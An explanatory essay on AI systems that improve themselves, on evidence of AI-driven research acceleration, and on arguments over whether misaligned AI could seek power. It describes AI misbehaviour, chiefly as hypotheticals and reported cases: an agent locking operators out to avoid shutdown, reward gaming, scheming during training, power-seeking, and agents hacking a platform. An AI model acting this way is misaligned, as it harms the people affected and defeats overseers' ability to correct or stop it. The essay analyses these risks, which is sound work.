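# Could AI systems that program themselves turn against humanity, and why can no one give the probability?

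## What would it mean for an AI system to program itself and turn against humanity?

Self-programming, in artificial intelligence (AI), means that a system changes its own code, training or tools, or does the work that produces its successor. Engineers have for years used AI models to help build newer ones, and the models' share of that work is growing. Some researchers fear that a system that helps build itself could come to act against the people who started the process and, in the worst case, end human control over the future or human life. Others think this fear comes from misunderstanding what software is. The argument goes back at least to 1960. Many participants now estimate the probability of the danger as a percentage, and critics reply that nobody has the data or the tested calculation needed to support one.

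Most of these systems are large language models, which produce text and computer code one small piece at a time. A model's behavior depends mainly on its weights, billions of numbers that an automatic process called training adjusts until the outputs score well on some measure. Ordinary code runs the model. Companies often add tools such as a web browser, along with a memory file and standing instructions. These additions make the model an agent, a system that can carry out a task over many steps. A system that programs itself can change its weights, the code that runs it, or any of these additions.

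### Four forms of self-programming

A program that edits its own source code comes closest to the everyday meaning of "programming itself." For example, a program that sorts lists could time itself, try a rewritten version of its sorting routine, and keep whichever version runs faster. The extreme case is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It could rewrite any part of itself, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite is an improvement.

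A language model's source code is short, and most of what the model can do depends on its weights, so researchers are interested in models that generate their own training data or update their own weights. For example, a model might write ten thousand arithmetic problems and attempt each one several times. A separate program then checks the answers, and further training on the correct solutions changes the weights. As long as people supply the checking program, they still decide what counts as a good answer. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, list a further step in which the model also grades its own work, so the process can change the standard of success too. They describe the reliability of these judgments as an open problem.

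An agent can also rewrite its tools, memory and instructions without changing its weights. Suppose a coding agent fails a job because it ran the tests with the wrong command. It writes the right command into its memory file, adds a small script that runs it, and does better next time. The change is modest, but it lasts, alters the agent's behaviour, and needs no training run. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of adaptation from improvement of the model itself, but say that both tend towards more autonomous learning.

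Other AI systems do the research that produces the next model. An agent writes the training code, runs an experiment that compares two training recipes, and reports which one works better. The company then uses that recipe for its next model. Strictly speaking, the agent has not changed itself, and its successor may share none of its weights. Yet companies talk about this form of self-programming most, and a mild version of it is not new. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun points out that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. The same article reports that Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, now leads 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision.

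Definitions of AI self-improvement differ in how much independence they require. Yang and colleagues require the improvement loop to run without continuous human supervision and each round to build on the results of the one before, but they allow outside teacher models and automatic graders. Weston and Foerster begin their list of meanings with ordinary training, which would include nearly every neural network. The most demanding meaning on their list is recursive self-improvement, in which the system can change its weights, data, objective, architecture and code to design ever more capable versions of itself. Weston and Foerster called this "currently theoretical" in December 2025. According to Fortune, some companies apply "recursive self-improvement" to any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process.

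The useful meaning lies in between, where self-programming is recursive if each improved system is better at making the next improvement. The list-sorting program fails this test because it gets faster at sorting but no better at rewriting programs.

### What counts as turning against humanity

An AI system turns against humanity when it takes harmful action that its makers did not intend, through competence rather than malfunction. The underlying fault is usually called misalignment, which means the system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its makers did not intend.

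A city could suffer the same blackout in three ways, only one of which would involve an AI system turning on people. In the first, a criminal tells an AI agent to attack the electricity grid and the agent obeys, which is human misuse. In the second, a program that controls the grid misreads a faulty sensor and shuts down the wrong lines, which is an accident. In the third, an agent has the job of keeping a long computation running, and when the grid operators are about to cut power to its building, it locks them out of their own controls. This is a case of a system turning on people, because nobody asked the agent to lock the operators out and nothing malfunctioned.

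Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as different routes that can combine, each with its own causes and safeguards. The routes overlap in practice. A misaligned system is a kind of accident from its makers' point of view, and a company that skips its safety tests to beat a rival is partly responsible for what follows. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because a safeguard that stops criminals from using a model does nothing about a model that is itself misaligned.

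None of this requires hatred or consciousness. The agent in the last blackout kept the power on as a step towards finishing the computation. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that more resources or continued operation could help a system reach some other objective. They also caution that it does not follow that every capable system must seek power or resist being stopped, which popular accounts tend to leave out.

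How bad the harm gets is a separate question from how it starts. A recoverable disaster may kill a great many people, but the survivors keep or rebuild enough of their civilisation to decide what happens next. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. For a single system, this might last only a few hours. If it becomes permanent and general, it amounts to what Sienicki and Sienicki call permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity has lost its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, though people may still be alive and even prosperous. Extinction means that no humans are left. Their list also includes irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can no longer restore a viable civilisation.

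These outcomes need different arguments. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, so a financial crash, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would not by itself kill everyone. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how the harm starts, how it spreads, why nobody stops it, and why adaptation and recovery fail. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the others. Permanent disempowerment could happen without a disaster, if people slowly hand over decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. A percentage for "AI catastrophe" therefore means little until its author says which outcome it covers. Extinction is one kind of catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than catastrophe as a whole.

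### Wiener, Samuel and Good

People feared machines before computers existed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, starts with the English writer Samuel Butler, who in 1863 wanted every machine destroyed before machines became the masters. The modern argument starts with machines' ability to learn. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

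Wiener's evidence, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), was a program that played checkers. It gave numerical weights to things like pieces gained and freedom of movement, and from time to time it reviewed past games and changed those weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the completely effective control of their makers. He added that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism may then come too late. For example, a bottle factory set to maximise output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped. Wiener therefore argued that people who use a fast machine they cannot interrupt should be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and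 not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or are "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer also laid down.

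Samuel was right that the machine has no will of its own, but Wiener's argument doesn't require one. It requires only that some of those subsidiary intentions be ones the programmer never foresaw and would have refused if asked. Samuel also relied on the programmer having written the rules, which was fair for checkers in 1960, when a person had chosen every factor the program could weigh. This fits a language model less well, because nobody writes its weights by hand. People still choose the training data and the measure of success, but Wiener was worried about precisely the gap between those choices and the resulting behaviour.

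Neither Samuel nor Wiener had a perfect record as a forecaster. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two decades later Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and described them as close to a paranoid obsession. The same comments quote a much calmer Wiener from 1952, who thought that computers would always be severely limited and that their dangers were those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is nearly the position Samuel later took against him. The twenty years that passed without the harm Wiener feared are only weak evidence against his fears, because the machines of that period could not do what he was describing.

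The self-programming part of the story comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes in full. Good still thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

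The argument does not show that a machine better than humans at designing AI could design one better than itself. Each further improvement might be harder than the last.

### What kind of number a probability is

Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good*, a page on an anonymous website that tracks such predictions, lists this forecast as a failure. A probability like this one can be any of three quite different things.

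A probability can be a counted frequency. If 3 out of every 1,000 houses in a district burn down each year, an insurer can put the yearly risk for a house there at 0.3%. The insurer needs a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the one in question, and it needs enough of them to count. Wiener had already described the lack of such cases for a machine that was to manage a nuclear war. He wrote that it could not learn from real wars, because humanity would probably be wiped out before there was enough experience to program it properly.

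A probability can come from a tested model. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a newly found asteroid will hit the Earth, though that asteroid has never hit anything, because the laws of motion they use have passed many tests on other bodies. In such cases, the event may be unprecedented even though the parts of the calculation have been tested.

Or it can be a credence, a person's degree of belief stated as a number. Good was a Bayesian, which means that he started from a personal belief and revised it as evidence came in. Gizmodo relates that he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data if any arose. The mathematics explains why he bothered. Under Bayes' rule,

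new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the claim is true ÷ how likely it is if the claim is false).

Under Bayes' rule, anyone who starts with a credence of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, but the rule does not specify where to start. Suppose one person begins with a credence of 1% that advanced AI will escape human control and another begins with 20%, and both then see a test result that is three times as likely if the claim is true. The first moves to about 3% and the second to about 43%, and neither has made a mistake.

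A credence also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance variation, like the next throw of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, like not knowing whether a die is loaded, which a few hundred throws would mostly resolve. Suppose someone says there is a 10% chance that training a very capable model produces a dangerous one. This might mean that each training run carries an independent 10% risk, so the chance of at least one dangerous model in ten runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Or it might mean that the training method is either sound every time or faulty every time, with a 10% chance that it is faulty, so the chance over ten runs is still 10%. Much of the uncertainty about AI turning against people seems to be epistemic, because there is a fact about how a given training method behaves and nobody knows it yet.

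The claim that no one can give the probability therefore means only that nobody has a counted frequency for this event, or a tested model that yields one. People have offered many credences, and whether a carefully formed credence counts as an estimate is part of the dispute.

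## How far do AI systems already program themselves?

Small research systems already rewrite their own code and then solve more problems. At the large AI companies, models write code and run experiments to help develop the next models, while people choose the direction and check the results. It is hard to establish how much this speeds up progress, because the companies hold nearly all the evidence.

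### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. In practice, nobody can supply such proofs for an agent that runs on a language model. A new testing tool, for instance, may help the agent in one setting and hinder it in another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a trial. The system changes its own code and then takes a coding test to see whether the change helped.

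It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then has five steps:

1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of agents. A high score raises an agent's chances and a large number of working offspring lowers them, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test attempts and proposes one new feature for itself.
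3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it looks strong.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even with a mediocre score. Otherwise the system discards it.

The archive keeps mediocre agents because a feature that does little at first may become useful several generations later, when another agent builds on it.

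After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test that involves changing existing Python programs, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs, and a procedure for reviewing proposed solutions. Zhang and colleagues warn that language models have probably seen SWE-bench problems in training. That could inflate the scores of both the first agent and the last, but it can't easily explain the rise, since both used the same model.

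Zhang and colleagues tested whether the process was recursive by comparing the full system with a version in which the original agent made all the changes. The full system did better, which is decent evidence that the later agents were better at modifying agents. This assumes that coding scores track the ability to modify oneself, which is plausible because self-modification is a coding task here, though scores can also rise through cheating.

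The agents could not change the tests, the program that ran the archive and picked the parents, or the weights of the underlying models, so all the gains came from better software around the models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a system could one day rewrite its own training scripts too, but they left this for later because training a model takes so much computing power.

Other projects have loosened some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points to two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a problem.

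Models also influence the weights of later models by selecting their training data. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which researchers had Llama-3-70B rate web pages for educational value, trained a filter on its ratings, and used the filter to pick training text. This raised scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 12%. People designed the filter and decided to use it, so this was one automated step in a process that people ran.

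### What the companies report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents finish real research tasks on their own. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with planning experiments and with research judgement, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

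OpenAI's researchers value coding agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, at list prices. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best agents for three months. These figures don't measure how much the agents speed up research.

A success rate near one half is also less impressive if someone has to check which attempts failed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimated how long a task can be if agents are to succeed 80% of the time. He found a limit of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour for vague or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because benchmark times come from generally skilled programmers, while an expert on the particular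 system may need only a tenth as long, but Naam argues that this does not explain the whole gap. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so fast exponential growth could close it within a couple of years, but he finds that the length of real tasks agents can complete is growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

The 26% that Fortune reported comes from the R&D Automation Index, one of two measures that Anthropic publishes. It measures the share of research that Claude leads. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this means work Claude does from start to finish while people supervise. The share was close to zero early in 2026.

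The other measure is the share of merged code (code added to the company's shared codebase) that Claude wrote. When an engineer decides what to build, has Claude write it, and approves the result, that code counts toward Claude's share, so the share could approach 100% while people still made every important decision. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures how much faster the next model arrives.

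### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

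The public part of the case depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi quotes this estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If the index had been gaining 10 points a year before, it would now be gaining 19.

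The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one version of the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other versions gave estimates from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. Rodriguez reports that almost every version came out near 2, so the low figures seem to be outliers.

However, the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison understates its progress.

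METR judged overall, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprising if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. The 80% applies to the acceleration, not to all progress. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old rate, half of its current progress is extra, and 80% of that half is 40% of the total. By this estimate, the company would still move at 1.2 times its old rate without the extra help from AI.

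Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual speed does not translate directly into company speed. The employees could be right about their own work even if the company speeds up much less. For example, if half of a project's time goes to coding and half to waiting for experiments, making the coding 12 times faster makes the whole project only about 1.8 times faster.

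### Reasons for doubt

The main difficulty is that outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

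The case for outside access is still strong. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR used figures in the private version of the same report to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of the leading indicators (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Both statements are true, but they give quite different impressions.

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the public scores differently. According to Rodriguez, he argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If the analysis allows for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. He may well be right, but outsiders cannot check that evidence. Naam also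 cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not establish how much came from AI.

The index covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's own warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, where success is harder to define. Much research is messy. For example, a choice of which idea to pursue may take months to prove right or wrong, so developers find it hard to train a model to make such choices by rewarding good answers.

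METR looked at this more directly two weeks later. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's chart of time horizons, which rates models by how long their tasks take people, and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing useful tests is part of AI research, so the models fell short at work that a self-programming system would have to do.

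### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even a genuine doubling would not mean that the process is about to grow without limit. Suppose each improvement in the models speeds up research enough to produce another improvement half as large. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so the feedback doubles the original gain and then fades. If each improvement instead produces another that is *r* times as large, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below 1. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the improvements continue until something else stops them, such as a shortage of computing power.

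One can therefore accept METR's estimate and still agree with Tom Cunningham and colleagues, who judged in September 2026 that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. METR's main conclusions in November do not overturn that judgement, but they make it less secure. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would block further progress over the next 12 months, and it saw a significant risk of still faster acceleration. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. A single year of faster progress also can't show whether Anthropic has moved to a new steady pace or is still speeding up.

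The disagreement is about how quickly improvements get harder to find, which Good's argument also left open. If each advance takes much more research than the last, AI labour has to grow quickly to keep the pace steady. Better data on messy, hard-to-grade research would help here, because a loop that automates only the gradable parts will be limited by how fast people can do the rest.

No company has shown a system that designs and trains its successor without people. Yang and colleagues envision such a system, in which people only start the process and the model then gathers and selects its own data, trains on it and evaluates the result. METR heard at Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. McCandlish interpreted METR's findings to mean that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous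 work would soon play a larger part. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

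## Why might a capable AI system act against the people who made it?

Faster self-programming endangers people only if some system in the chain works against them. The standard argument that one might do so has five premises, and none of them mentions self-programming:

1. Training selects for behaviour, so a system can end up with goals that its makers did not intend.
2. Some of these goals will differ from what people want.
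3. Most goals are easier to achieve for a system that stays in operation and gains resources.
4. People stand in the way of both.
5. A capable enough system could prevail over them.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different goals would all tend to keep themselves running and acquire resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this claim its standard form and added that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend the whole argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* places the book in a series of warnings that includes Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

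In remarks reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), the psychologist Steven Pinker criticized this style of reasoning, complaining of people "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". An argument of this kind does fail if any step fails, so each premise needs its own support.

### Goals that nobody intended

A system's training score depends on its behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also picked up the goal of collecting keys, and in a new setting with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The score can also reward the wrong thing. Another agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry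 tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and it left their descendants with a taste for sweetness. Nothing in the ancestral environment would have revealed the difference between wanting energy and wanting sweetness, because sweet food also contained energy. People later invented sweeteners that contain none.

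The premise would be false if training on good behaviour reliably produced the intended goals, even in situations unlike the training. The philosopher Thorstad thinks that broad training makes this more likely. He disputes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would do this, and it said no and gave the right moral reasons. He also argues that the known cases of misgeneralisation often involve very simple agents, and that none shows an error nearly as severe as a catastrophe would require.

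The GPT-4o answer is weaker evidence than he suggests. It shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan described in a chat, but not how an agent would act thousands of steps into a job. Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents of that kind could very likely have explained why they shouldn't do so.

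Another unstated assumption is that training produces anything worth calling a goal. Katja Grace (2021) discusses one reason to expect it, which is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose by its own standards, for example by paying to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A again. The agent therefore has a reason to repair such preferences, and theding process that produces agents, whether design or selection for success, might favour consistent ones. These pressures may be weak.

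Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately use the word "want" loosely. Whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is, they write, "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that whether a machine really wants things affects predictions of what it will do. It doesn't affect predictions of Stockfish's chess, since the program will defend its king either way. But Stockfish has only ever pursued a win through chess moves, and the argument for conflict concerns systems that would pursue an outcome by any available means. Showing that a system "wants" something in the loose sense doesn't establish that it would do this.

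### The dispute over counting

If training leaves many goals possible, some researchers have tried to estimate the chance of a bad one by counting them. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined scheming, in which a model behaves well during training because good behaviour will help it gain power later. A model with almost any long-term goal could have this reason to behave well, whether the goal concerned paperclips or prime numbers. Only a narrow range of goals matches what the developers intended, so on a simple count, most of the goals with which a model could pass training would make it a schemer.

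Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in a 2024 essay that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. Many possible rules would let a network correctly label 1,000 photos of cats and dogs it was trained on. Vastly more of those rules fail on new photos than work on them, so if counting rules were a good guide, the network should fail too. In practice such networks often do well on new photos, because training does not pick at random from the rules that fit. Belrose and Pope concluded that the number of possible bad goals is no evidence about which goals training will find.

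Carlsmith replies that his argument does not need every goal to be equally likely. He had already distinguished a strict counting argument from a hazier version, which he preferred. In the hazier version, he argues that training could produce a scheming model in many ways and that nobody has convincingly explained why it would avoid all of them, so the possibility deserves real weight.

Belrose and Pope seem right about the strict counting argument, but their comparison with image networks is less effective against the hazier version. Engineers know that image networks generalise because they have tested them on new photos. A scheming model would also behave well on new tests, so good results are weaker evidence about a model's goals than about its ability to recognise images. Still, we can't infer a probability from the fact that nobody has ruled out scheming. How much weight the possibility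 deserves depends on how training works, which counting leaves out.

Counting the goals that differ from the intended ones, even correctly, would not show that the differences matter. Thorstad imagines a system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The system is misaligned by most definitions, but it is no cause for worry. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to people losing control, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed that loss. It is therefore nearly certain that some goals will differ from ours at least slightly, but very uncertain whether they will differ in the way the argument requires.

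### Why most goals favour staying on

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have the same intermediate aims. Suppose one system has to prove a theorem, another to plant trees and a third to run a shop. None of them can do its job while switched off, and all three could probably do more with extra money and computing power. The wiki article *Instrumental convergence* also gives an example of inferring a purpose from the means. Someone who found a huge machine strung with superconducting cables could tell that aliens had built it for some purpose without knowing which, because so many purposes call for such a machine. Bostrom's list of intermediate aims also includes keeping one's goals unchanged, although Rhyss (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, denies that rationality requires this.

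*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves part of the claim for a simplified world, which has a fixed set of states and a fixed set of actions leading from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

Take a robot that makes one choice. If it accepts shutdown, it ends up in the state "off" and stays there for good. If it stays on, it can settle permanently in the library, the workshop or the garden. Draw a reward for each of these four end states, independently and from the same continuous distribution, and suppose that only the final state counts. The optimal policy then heads for whichever state has the highest reward. All four draws have the same chance of being the highest, and ties have probability zero, so

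P(staying on is optimal) = P(the highest reward is in the library, workshop or garden) = ¾.

With 99 end states on the "on" side, the figure would be 99%. Staying on is usually the better choice because it leads to more places where the best reward might be, not because the robot fears death. For the same reason, the robot will usually not settle in the library, which is also just one state out of four. But it can pass through the library on the way to somewhere better, whereas it cannot leave "off", so it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

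The general proof does not depend on random draws. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest reward falls outside "off". Turner and colleagues proved that a similar majority appears whenever one action leads to a copy of everything the other action leads to, and more besides. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player next to a ghost can die at once or go on to reach thousands of other final positions. For most ways of rewarding those positions, including ones unrelated to the normal score, the optimal policy is to avoid dying at once.

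The paper also defines power as the reward an agent could obtain from a state, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, "off" is worth 0.5 on average, while a choice among three states is worth 0.75. In this sense, the robot that stays on has more power. However, seeking power is not always optimal. The paper includes an environment in which it is a detour for most reward functions.

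### Whether real systems fit the theorem

"Most reward functions" means most of the possible ones, and developers do not choose among those at random. If they give "off" the highest reward whenever someone presses the button, the share of cases in which staying on is optimal falls from three in four to zero. The three-in-four figure also assumes that the three rooms' rewards are independent. If the robot has a narrow goal that all three rooms serve equally well, the rooms share one randomly drawn reward, and staying on is optimal only half the time. Turner and colleagues accept that some reward functions are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good one, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

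The theorem also covers only optimal policies in a finite world that the agent can fully observe, and real systems are rarely optimal at anything complicated. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites related work by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who argue formally that an agent that has learned one of the goals compatible with its training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. But *The Veto Variable* also notes that Turner has since warned against assuming that trained systems optimise reward. Reward is the signal that adjusts a model's weights during training, and the finished model may have no representation of it, just as a person with a sweet tooth may not care about calories.

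The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more limited result in *Instrumental Divergence*, where he used decision theory to work out what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He found that such an agent tends to leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and prefer choices that keep more choices available later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources. He judged that this supports the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) quotes his remark that the dangers of AI are "not easily identified from the armchair".

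Gallow's third tendency, which favors keeping later choices open, gives some support to instrumental convergence because shutdown usually removes those choices. But a tendency does little to help predict a takeover. If an agent has a thousand options and one of them is to seize a power station, a bias could make that option ten times as likely as the average one and still leave its probability at 1%.

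Thorstad's objection applies even if power would help with nearly every goal. He distinguishes the claim that something would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI system could likewise have several goals that limit one another. Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, makes a similar point from Kant's ethics, in which an agent acts only on principles that it could will everyone to follow. A system that held to a rule against resisting shutdown would let people turn it off even when staying on was useful. The argument then depends on whether training can instil such a rule firmly enough.

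### When people are in the way

A capable AI system might act against people because they can interfere with its goals. They can switch it off, change its goals, or use electricity and computer chips that it could have used. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people might build a rival system. This reason would not apply to a system whose goals were modest enough that nobody had reason to stop it, or to one that did better by trading with people than by fighting them. For example, a system that has to finish a report by Friday would gain little from taking power over people.

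Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with an extreme example from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander helped write. In it, an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels until it finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment". It then kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

Steven Pinker has long held that stories about AI turning on its makers attribute human ambition to software. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quotes his jibe about "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination", and readers there replied that he had missed instrumental convergence. They had a point, because an agent with no lust for domination could still seek control as a means to some dull goal.

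The reply gives no reason to expect an AI system to seek so much control. Thorstad notes that most people seek some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Anyone who argues that humans would lose control because resources are useful to an AI system has to show that the system would seek power to that degree and accept the harm to everyone else. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when, or why, power-seeking policies tend to disempower others. Their toy worlds contain an off switch but usually no people with interests of their own, a large omission for an argument about conflict.

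### Whether such a system could prevail

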